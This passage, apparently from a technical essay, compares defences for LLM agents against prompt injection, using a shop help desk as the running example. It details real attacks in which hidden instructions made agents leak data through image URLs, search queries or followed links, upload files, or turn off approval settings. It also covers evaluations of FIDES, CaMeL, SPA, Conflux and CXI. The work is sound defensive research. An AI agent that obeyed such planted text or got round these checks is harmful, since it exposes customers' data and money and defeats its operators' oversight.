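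That reply makes the rule consistent, but it also means the three properties are not independent. A tool that can change an important record gives an agent both B and C, so an agent that reads outsiders' text can't have such a tool unless someone checks how the agent uses it.

The shop's agent must read both outsiders' text and private records, so it always has properties A and B. Under the trifecta, it must lose every way of sending data out, but it could still edit records and issue refunds. Under the Rule of Two, it also loses editing and refunds, or needs approval for them. Even an ordinary reply is a problem under both rules, because it goes to the person who wrote the ticket. An attacker who asks for another customer's details can receive them in the reply, without naming an outside address.

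### Splitting the tools

The least disruptive change is to divide tools by their effect. OpenAI's guide treats searching tickets, changing records, sending data outside and administering the service as different risks, even when one product offers them all. The shop could give its agent a different set for each task:

| Task | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new tickets | New tickets | Nothing | Nothing |
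| Answer a ticket | That ticket and the sender's orders | The ticket's status | A reply to that ticket |
| Refund an order | That order | One refund, up to the order's value | Nothing |

If the software grants tools according to the task, an agent summarising tickets has no refund tool for a stranger to exploit. The software must determine the task from the employee's request. If it granted the refund tool whenever a ticket seemed to call for a refund, a stranger could give the agent that tool by complaining about a late parcel.

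Limits can also apply within a tool. A builder can allow a workspace agent to email only recipients at one domain, or to read only a single document. These constraints limit the agent's requests but don't filter the results. In OpenAI's example, an agent barred from searching email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing that word through another search.

The sets need maintenance because a vendor can change a tool after the shop has approved it. For example, an update may add a write action to a connector that only reads today. OpenAI recommends keeping new actions off until the connector's owner has reviewed them, and testing tools in combination. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends messages may each look acceptable, but together they can leak the records.

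### When reading sends data out

Sorting tools into those that read and those that act is difficult because many that seem only to read also send data. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both sent data out in an image URL. Fetching a web page or clicking a link sends the same kind of request, so an agent can leak data through either.

Search queries can leak data too. Willison describes a September 2025 attack on Notion, a workplace note-taking product. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for Notion's agent to collect client data and put it in a web search. The search tool accepted web addresses as well as ordinary queries, so the search sent the data to the attacker's server. An administrator looking at the list of tools would have seen only a search function.

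Anthropic had anticipated this problem in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool refused addresses that the model had composed itself, and opened only those that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that the last category was enough. His site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. One choice among 26 links conveys

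log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

so a ten-letter name takes ten page requests. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched.

An email can leak data even when its only recipient is the person who owns that data. In May 2026 researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The email could contain an external image, and opening the message sent data to the image's server.

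Lists of approved destinations can also fail when an attacker has an account at one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor made it upload a user's files to an attacker's account there.

A tool that appears only to search can also change things. For example, `find`, a standard command for locating files, can run a program on each file it finds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* therefore recommends giving an agent a purpose-built search tool instead.

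A better test than the label "read-only" is whether anyone outside the tenant can see the agent's requests. A query to the shop's own database passes this test, but a web search fails because the search company sees the query. The shop therefore has to decide whether it trusts that company with customer data.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, applies this idea to ChatGPT by limiting outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model or distorting its answer. OpenAI presents it as an option for people at elevated risk because the restrictions remove some useful functions. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against determined attempts to steal data.

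### Withdrawing permission after reading

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The shop could enforce this in the code that carries out tool calls. As soon as a tool returned something an outsider had written, the code would disable every tool that changes records or sends data, and the model's output could not re-enable them. This is close to Biba's low-water mark policy.

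Meta describes a two-stage version. An agent first researches a question on the internet without access to private data. It then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. This switch must be permanent because the web pages are still in the agent's context, and an instruction in one of them could affect anything it does later.

A new session clears the context only if the agent carries nothing over from the old one. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that a model that reads a hostile instruction may repeat it in its output, so a saved summary can bring that instruction into the next session. The software therefore has to record which stored text came from outsiders, even if an agent has since rewritten it.

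At the help desk, the agent would lose those tools as soon as it read its first ticket. It could still look up the customer's order and draft a reply, but the employee would have to send the reply and issue any refund. That saves less work than full automation, though for many complaints the reading and drafting take most of the time.

A less restrictive design, plan-then-execute, fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any third-party content. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their manager, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the email's contents.

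Plans suit requests that determine the steps in advance, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that most email and calendar requests do. Complaints often don't, because a decision such as whether to refund a late parcel depends on the complaint. The shop's plan would have to allow a refund for every ticket or for none.

### Asking a person

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep its tools but makes it wait for someone to confirm certain actions. OpenAI's workspace agents ask before write actions by default, but an agent's author can change this.

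The person approving an action needs enough information to judge it. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An employee asked only whether the agent may use email can't tell that it would send a named customer's home address to someone who has never dealt with the shop. For a refund, the employee needs the amount and the courier's delivery record. These facts should come from the shop's own systems, because the agent's explanation may only repeat what the stranger claimed.

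Even a careful reader can miss stolen data, because an attacker can make an agent encode it in characters that don't appear on screen, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes. The paper also advises against exempting messages to colleagues. Even if no data leaves the company, a hijacked agent could ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

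Approval also can't undo what the agent has already done. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads a sensitive customer case and drafts an external message. A person can stop the message, but by then the agent has read the case, and the data could still leave by a route that needs no approval.

Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" on everything as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports this prediction with data from its coding agent, whose users approved 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent,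 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only 6 that it had missed. From these numbers we can work out what both checks would have achieved together:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
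|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 13.6 percent overall, so the commands that the software missed may also have been harder for people to recognise. This evidence is weak because it rests on only six cases.

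The results may not carry over to a help desk. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a shell command is harder to read than a request to refund $40. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. Willison accepts that people approve too readily, but points out that auto mode still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence about prompt injection.

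If the testers' rate did apply, employees would stop about 3 of the 20 hijacked actions expected from the 10,000 poisoned tickets and approve the other 17. Asking less often might help. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concerned the plan's quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it seems worth a decision. Fewer requests may not be enough, however, because testers missed more than 80 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

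People also turn approval requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant approvals: a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, and a setting that skips every request. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with that kind of bypass.

The agent must also be unable to change approval settings, or an attacker can disable them before asking for anything dangerous. In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported such a flaw in OpenAI's tool for building workspace agents. If an employee clicked an attacker's link, the tool created a new agent under the employee's account, following instructions in the link. Those instructions could also turn off approval for the employee's connected apps. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that the new agent reused permissions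 the employee had already granted, so no new consent request appeared. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after the report by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions.

The link was the entry point, but the underlying weakness was that the builder accepted changes to security settings through the same text that described what to build. A safer design keeps those settings on a page that only an administrator can open and gives no agent a tool to change them.

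### A reader without tools

The fourth design divides the work between two models. Willison's 2023 proposal has a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model, which has tools but never sees the text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest ticket, the process is:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the ticket.
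2. The controller stores the ticket under a label, such as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the ticket to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the employee.
6. The controller replaces the label with the summary and displays it.

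The separation doesn't depend on how persuasive the stranger's instruction is. Even if the instruction takes over the quarantined model, that model has no tool for looking up a customer or issuing a refund. The privileged model has those tools but receives only the labels.

The privileged model often needs some information about the ticket to decide what to do. Willison allows the reader to pass on an answer from a fixed list, provided the controller checks that it is on the list. Suppose the shop uses eight categories, such as late parcel, damaged item and billing question. The stranger can then influence the actor by at most

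log₂ 8 = 3 bits per ticket.

That is enough to choose the wrong category but not to convey an address or a new instruction. The stranger could also have got the "late parcel" category by writing an ordinary complaint about a late parcel.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* extends this to large collections with a design called map-reduce. A separate reader handles each document and returns a value in a strict format, and the software then combines them. The shop manager could use this to find out which products caused the most complaints. Each reader would see one ticket and return a product from the catalogue, and ordinary code would count the results. A poisoned ticket could add one false complaint to the total but couldn't affect how a reader handled any other ticket.

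The weakness is in the labelled text. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, the stranger may control what the draft says, even though the privileged model decides whether to send it. If the quarantined model also had access to other customers' records, it could put their details in the draft. If it extracts an email address from a ticket and the privileged model sends a message to the address under that label, the stranger can choose the recipient. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness by tracking where each value came from.

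Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes for a worse assistant. One programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model defeats the arrangement. An attacker can still use the text on screen to trick the user, for example into copying private data into the attacker's web page.

### The four designs at the help desk

Suppose an employee asks the agent to work through the morning's tickets, including the stranger's. The shop could set up each design like this:

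- **Split tools:** the agent can read tickets and customer accounts and reply to tickets. Refunds and new emails need a separate request from the employee.
- **Withdrawal:** the agent loses every tool that changes records or sends data once it has read a ticket.
- **Approval:** the agent keeps all its tools, but the employee confirms each reply, email and refund.
- **Reader and actor:** a reader sees one ticket and returns a category. The actor uses the category and the shop's own order records to choose a standard reply or a refund. A reader's summary goes only to the employee.

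| | Split tools | Withdrawal | Approval | Reader and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarise tickets** | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| **Answer an honest complaint** | Works | Draft only | Works once approved | Standard replies only |
| **Refund a late parcel** | Needs a separate request | Employee issues it | Works once approved | Works if the records show a delay |
| **Attack: email a customer's details to an outside address** | Blocked | Blocked | Depends on the employee | Blocked |
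| **Attack: put those details in a reply to the stranger** | Not blocked | Blocked unless the employee sends the draft | Depends on the employee | Blocked |
| **Attack: refund the stranger's order** | Blocked in this session | Blocked | Depends on the employee | Succeeds only if the records show a delay |
| **Attack: show the employee a false summary** | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

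Splitting the tools still lets the agent leak data through its reply because it can read every customer's account. The shop could prevent most of these leaks by limiting the agent to the sender's own account, as the "Answer a ticket" task did. Approval preserves the most useful work, but how well it protects depends on how closely the employee pays attention. Using the reader and actor together blocks the most attacks while keeping automatic replies, although the shop has to foresee the categories and write the replies in advance.

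*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends combining designs, which the shop could do by handling common and unusual tickets differently. The reader and actor could handle common complaints automatically. Any ticket the reader couldn't categorise would go to an employee, with a draft reply from an agent that can't send it. If 8,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly tickets fell into the standard categories, employees would handle the other 2,000, and the 8,000 would need their approval only for unusually large refunds. But a stranger could deliberately write a ticket that fits no category, so that an employee reads the agent's draft and decides whether to send it.

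## Can a system check who influenced an action before allowing it?

Suppose the kitchen shop's help desk receives two identically worded refund requests for order 4417. The shop's refunds manager wrote one in the staff portal, and a stranger wrote the other in the contact form. The agent should act only on the manager's request, but it can't tell the two apart if it receives only the text.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that a deterministic rule that sees only the user's request and the text the model reads cannot always decide correctly whether to allow an action. They compare two runs with the same request and the same text. The text's author has permission to perform the requested action in the first run but not in the second. The rule must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in the second run if it allows the action and wrong in the first if it refuses.

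A better model can't avoid this, because its input doesn't show who wrote the ticket, which is what separates the two runs. Adding the author's name to the ticket helps only if trusted software adds it, since a stranger can type the manager's name too. The system therefore has to establish authorship outside the model, for example from the author's login. The proof shows that a model can't guarantee protection, but the best models still achieve low attack success rates because they can recognise many hostile requests by their content.

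Records of authorship and permission may show that the employee is allowed to refund either of two orders, but not which one the employee meant. The model still has to choose the action, and other software then decides whether to allow it.

### Labels that follow the text

Software can keep track of authorship by attaching a label to every piece of data and updating the labels as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. The basic method has three steps:

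1. **Label each input.** The employee's request starts out trusted. When a tool returns a ticket, the software marks the stranger's message as untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data.
2. **Combine the labels.** Once the agent has read the ticket, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does anything the model writes next.
3. **Check the labels at the tool call.** A tool with important effects runs only if the conversation and the arguments behind the call are trusted. A tool that sends data runs only if every recipient may read that data.

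The untrusted label works much like a low integrity level in Biba's model. Labels can also hold lists of people, which combine in opposite ways:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read one record and Ben, Chloe and Dev are allowed to read another, only Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a summary of both. If the same names were instead the possible writers of each record, all four people could have influenced the summary.

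These checks stop both of the stranger's attacks. The refund fails because the conversation is untrusted by the time the model proposes it. The email fails for the same reason, and also because the outside address isn't a permitted reader of another customer's details.

The software marks the whole conversation because it can't trace an output to the part of the input that led to it. Older security tools follow a value through each instruction of an ordinary program. According to *PACE* (2026), a provenance system for agents, this fails when data passes through steps the software can't inspect, as it does in an agent. FIDES therefore treats everything the model wrote as possibly affected by everything it read. This is safe, but one ticket can disable the agent's most useful tools for the rest of the session.

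### Keeping the ticket out of the plan

FIDES reduces this problem with a selective version of the dual-model pattern. It hides only the parts of a tool's result that are less trusted than the conversation, and stores them in variables. The planning model might see a ticket's number and arrival time, but not its message. It can still pass the message to another tool or to the quarantined model by using the variable's name.

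The check can then trust a tool call without trusting everything in it. If the employee asks the agent to forward a complaint to a colleague, the employee's request determines the tool and the recipient, so both are trusted. The complaint can remain untrusted because it affects only the body of the message.

This works when a task's steps don't depend on what the data contains. If the agent has to decide whether a ticket is a refund request, the planning model needs some information from the message. The quarantined model can provide it by choosing an answer from a fixed list, as in Willison's design. FIDES also records that restriction in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted ticket and still reject free text from it.

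Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the dual-model pattern with plan-then-execute. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and the interpreter checks that record against each tool's policy.

The guarantee depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool. The programming language also matters. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end.

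Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, uses such a language, with six kinds of step, including calling a tool, choosing between branches and showing a result. Because every dependency is visible in the plan, a checker can trace the labels through all the branches before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, SPA stops rather than asking the model to try again, since repeated feedback could help the model revise an unsafe plan until it passed.

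Tracking values doesn't catch every leak. If an agent calls one tool for wealthy customers and another for everyone else, anyone who sees the calls can tell which group a customer belongs to without seeing any customer data. FIDES doesn't prevent this because doing so would block too many ordinary tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks from their own system, one of which used an error that an attacker could trigger.

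### When every contributor needs permission

A single trust label is too coarse for many workplaces. Suppose the shop lets warehouse staff correct delivery addresses but not issue refunds. Labeling their notes as trusted means the notes can influence refunds, but labeling them as untrusted prevents the agent from using them to correct an address.

Conflux avoids this by keeping the name of every principal whose information reached the action. It then looks up each principal's permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system. Let *C*(*e*, *a*) be the set of principals who influenced action *a* in session *e*, including the authors of the values in its arguments. Let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that principal *u* may perform the action. Conflux permits the action only if *C*(*e*, *a*) is known and not empty, and

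*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* ∈ *C*(*e*, *a*).

The agent can therefore do only what every contributor could have done themselves. Adding a member to *C* can shrink the set of permitted actions but cannot expand it.

At the shop, the employee and the refunds manager may issue refunds, while customers and strangers may not. The rule gives these results:

| What the agent has read | Who influenced the refund | Who lacks permission | Decision |
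|---|---|---|---|
| Only the employee's request | Employee | Nobody | Allowed |
| The refunds manager's note | Employee, manager | Nobody | Allowed |
| The stranger's ticket | Employee, stranger | Stranger | Refused |
| An honest customer's complaint | Employee, customer | Customer | Refused |
| A note with no recorded author | Employee, unknown | Cannot be determined | Refused |

The stranger's refund fails even if the model follows the planted instruction, so no part of the system has to recognise the ticket as an attack. But the honest customer's refund fails for the same reason. The system also blocks any other action influenced by the ticket that the ticket's author isn't allowed to perform, such as changing the priority of a case or editing a delivery address.

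The order in which the agent reads things also matters, because if it opens a stranger's ticket first, the stranger joins the list of contributors to whatever follows. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that the agent issue the refunds an employee has already requested before it opens any tickets, or read each ticket in a separate branch so that a hostile one would not affect the handling of the others. Neither method helps when the refund depends on the complaint in the ticket.

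The shop could instead give customers permission to refund their own late orders. The rule would then allow those refunds, even for customers who lied about the delay.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent if several conditions hold. Every action must pass through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, and the action that runs must be the one that was checked. Permissions must not change between the check and the action. The most demanding condition is that the system must have a complete record of everyone who influenced the model or the action.

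The proof covers actions such as refunds but not messages, which have separate checks on who may see the data. It would therefore cover the stranger's refund, but one of those checks would have to stop the email containing a customer's details.

### Releasing one order number

The shop needs a way to use a fact from a complaint without giving its author control over the refund. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, provides one in a system called CXI. It divides authority over a tool call into three parts:

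- **Fields:** each argument that affects what the call does must come from an authorised source.
- **Effect:** if an argument contains something that another program will interpret, such as a database command or a change to code, the system must authorise the resulting change.
- **Invocation:** someone with authority must have permitted this call to happen, at this point and this number of times.

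A valid order number and the correct amount don't show that anyone approved a refund. One approval also doesn't justify two refunds, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash can carry out a single approved action several times. To prevent this, the system that issued the approval has to keep a permanent count of its uses. *AgentCap* (2026) points out that a credential's expiry date or rate limit can't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call made within the same limits.

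CXI lets a value from untrusted text fill one field after trusted code has validated it. Santos-Grueiro's example is a file path taken from an error log, which may tell a tool which file to open but not which tool to use. The shop could treat an order number the same way:

1. A model reads the complaint and proposes 4417 as the order number. At this point the number is still untrusted.
2. Ordinary code checks the number's format, finds the order in the shop's records and confirms that it belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.
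3. The code issues a release that allows 4417 in the order-number field of the refund tool and nowhere else.
4. The shop's records supply the amount and the original payment card. Permission to make the refund comes from the employee, or from a rule that refunds parcels when the courier's data shows a delay.
5. A final check confirms that all of these permissions belong to the same call. It then uses up the permission to make the call, so the refund can't run twice.

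If the customer has four orders, the ticket can determine which of them the agent considers, but it can't change the amount or send the money to another card. The agent may copy the complaint into an internal note as plain data, but the text becomes untrusted input again if another agent reads it.

Much of the safety comes from step 2. If the code checked only that the order existed, the stranger could name somebody else's order. If the code relied on the name typed into the contact form, the stranger could pretend to be the customer. A person has to write these checks because the software can't determine which ones the shop needs.

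Writing the policies for such a check takes considerable work. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 tools and other points where an agent could cause an effect, with 149 fields in total, and found 18 problems in the first version, nine of them serious. Some policies accepted approval written in ordinary language, and others allowed a validated value into more places than intended. Santos-Grueiro corrected the policies before the final evaluation, but each business would have to do the same work for its own tools. Many developers would be starting from very little. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks, none of which checked the values in individual tool calls by default.

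Conflux is less flexible with the order number. It normally keeps the customer recorded as a contributor to that value, so the refund still requires the customer's permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave open the question of when a system could safely remove a contributor from the record after validating what they wrote.

### What the tests show

Researchers have tested many of these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures usefulness and security together. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. An agent receives one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. To test security, the benchmark places an attack somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email, a web page or the file itself. The attacker might want the agent to send money to another account.

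The first version had 629 pairings of tasks and attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 in later versions. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

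An agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so the number of tasks an agent completes matters as much as that rate. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o in both. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
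| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. The checks reduced successful attacks to zero for both agents, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered about 8 percentage points of the lost work on average. The gain was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, because it made better use of the variables.

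Much of the remaining loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks prevent.

Hiding untrusted data can also lead an agent to make a decision without some of the relevant evidence. In one banking test, the task was to change a password if the account contained a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model saw only trusted details such as dates and amounts. It judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The agent broke no rule, and the test counted this as a success.

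The result of zero successful attacks also depended on unusually good labels. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A business would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

CaMeL reduced task completion less than FIDES did. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These results don't establish that CaMeL is the better design, because the two systems were tested with different models and under different conditions.

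For SPA, a fixed plan provided nearly all the protection that the benchmark could measure. Without the label checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, all of them in banking. With the checks, none succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell by almost half. These figures aren't enough to judge whether the checks are worth that loss, because the attacks planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. The checks matter more for planted values, such as the false bank account, and the test provides little evidence about those.

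Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 tasks in code repositories:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| Model's output could not be parsed | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed change | 61 |
| Authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

None of the 400 produced an observed escape, meaning a field, effect or call that ran without authority. In a separate set of adversarial cases, the models proposed an unauthorised value 196 times out of 300, and none of those proposals took effect. As with Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials, zero is the expected result when the software applies a correct policy. The 58 percent completion rate is a better guide to whether a business could use the system. The 61 tasks that lacked authorisation are the failures most clearly caused by the checks, while many of the others reflect the model's output.

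A smaller test of 20 attacks supports checking all three kinds of authority. The full system stopped all 20, while a simplified system that tracked only the origin of each argument stopped 12, and one that controlled calls but left out the field check stopped 8. Santos-Grueiro chose the attacks to illustrate particular weaknesses, so these counts don't measure how common the weaknesses are.

Agents safely completed 199 of 720 runs in CXI's AgentDojo evaluation. That total combines six experimental conditions, only some of which used the full check, so it doesn't show how much work the check prevented.

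Conflux has no comparable evidence. The agents in its AgentDojo runs only read data, so none attempted an action that the rule might have blocked. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge this limit on their evidence. They have a proof and tests on small formal models, but nobody yet knows how many ordinary tasks an agent could finish under the rule.

Other systems have similar drawbacks. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used deterministic checks on the origin of data and recorded refusals in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. It also found that rewriting a parameter could bypass a check.

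Most of these tests used attacks written before the defence existed, a method that Nasr and colleagues had already shown was unreliable. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written rules but doesn't track where the arguments came from. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent.

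This is mildly encouraging for checks outside the model. An attacker can't persuade a deterministic rule to make an exception. But the experiment used one small model and one handwritten attack, and the attack may have been weak. An attacker could also look for harmful actions that the rules already allow or try to corrupt the labels.

### When the record of authorship is wrong

All of these systems depend on accurate provenance, and ordinary office work makes provenance records inaccurate. For example, when an employee pastes a stranger's paragraph into a note labeled with only the employee's name, Conflux's list of contributors omits the stranger, and the agent may issue the refund.

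Buckley and Schroeder de Witt exclude this by assumption. If *A*(*d*) is the set of recorded authors of document *d*, then for every source *s* of that document they require

*A*(*s*) ⊆ *A*(*d*).

A copy must keep the original's full list of authors. Software can enforce this when an agent copies text through a tool that preserves labels. Enforcement is much harder when a person copies a paragraph from a web page or types up what they heard on a phone call.

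The same weakness affects the employee's own request, which most systems treat as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request, which makes the trusted label wrong from the start. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but one missing label could then stop useful work.

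Imports force this choice for many records at once. Suppose the shop moves 20,000 old tickets from another help desk, and the new software records the import account as the author of all of them. If that account has administrator rights, every ticket from a stranger gains an administrator's authority. If the software instead marks the authors as unknown, Conflux blocks any controlled action that those tickets influence. To avoid both problems, the shop would need the original senders' identities, which its old system may never have verified.

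A cautious system can record everyone who might have written a piece of data. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured the drawbacks of this approach in 351 small symbolic cases, without a language model. The task could be completed securely in 208 cases, and another 48 contained an action that the system should have stopped.

| Whose permissions the system checked | Secure tasks wrongly refused | Unsafe actions allowed |
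|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Authenticated contributors | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The cautious record listed 8.6 people on average, while the authenticated one listed 3.1. Checks using either record stopped every unsafe action, but those using the cautious record also refused about one in six secure tasks because it included people who hadn't contributed. Better identification of authors can therefore make an agent more useful without loosening the rule. The cases assume that the authenticated record is correct, and getting it right is the hard part in practice.

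Summaries can lose the record of who wrote the original text, even when no person copies anything. Many agents save short notes about earlier work for use in later sessions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider's text can turn into an apparent preference of the user. A web page recommends a procedure, and the agent saves a note that describes it as the user's usual practice. When a later task retrieves the note, the model treats it as the user's own history.

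In tests based on AgentDojo, between 95.8 and 100 percent of the saved notes misrepresented their source in this way, depending on the model that wrote them. On a set of invented cases, attacks through one model's notes succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, and a prompt-injection filter did not change that rate. Summarising had removed the wording that the filter might have recognised but kept the part that prompted the action.

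Xu and colleagues propose a rule for memory much like Biba's, in which no statement has more authority than its least trusted source. Their system stores the source separately from the text and compares it with the risk of the proposed action. A note based on a web page can help the agent find information, but it can't authorise a purchase or a password change unless the user has confirmed that action through the interface. Text claiming that the user has confirmed the action doesn't count as confirmation. In tests with intact source records, the system blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that false records break the protection.

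SPA applies a similar rule to stored results. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The planning model receives a description of the saved item but not its contents. When the plan retrieves the invoice, its original label returns with it, so the attacker's bank account is still marked untrusted on Tuesday. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. The checks again sharply reduced task completion, from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. Girrens and Wang note that the attacks weren't designed for stored data, so this is a weak test of delayed attacks.

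Even if every document is labelled perfectly, the labels can fail to identify someone who influenced the agent by withholding a document. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, delivers a genuine message from one person and suppresses a conflicting message from another. At the shop, such a gateway could deliver a customer's complaint about a missing parcel but hold back the customer's later message saying it had arrived. The complaint would be labelled with the correct author, and the agent might refund the order unnecessarily. To meet the conditions of the Conflux proof, the system would have to record the gateway's operator as a contributor, even though the operator wrote nothing that the agent read.

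## What harm is left when every permission check passes?

Permission and authorship checks apply when an agent calls a tool. An outsider who only wants to change what the agent tells its user may not have to get past any of them. Even if the agent reads only permitted data and takes no forbidden action, its answer can still cost somebody money.

### A two-cent transfer

bunq is a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant called Finn. According to bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), customers often ask it how much they spent on groceries that month. To answer such questions, the assistant fetches the customer's transactions and passes them to a language model. Each transaction has a description, which the sender of the payment can write.

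Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how an outsider could use that field. They work for Blue41, a security company that tested the assistant for the bank. The attack went as follows:

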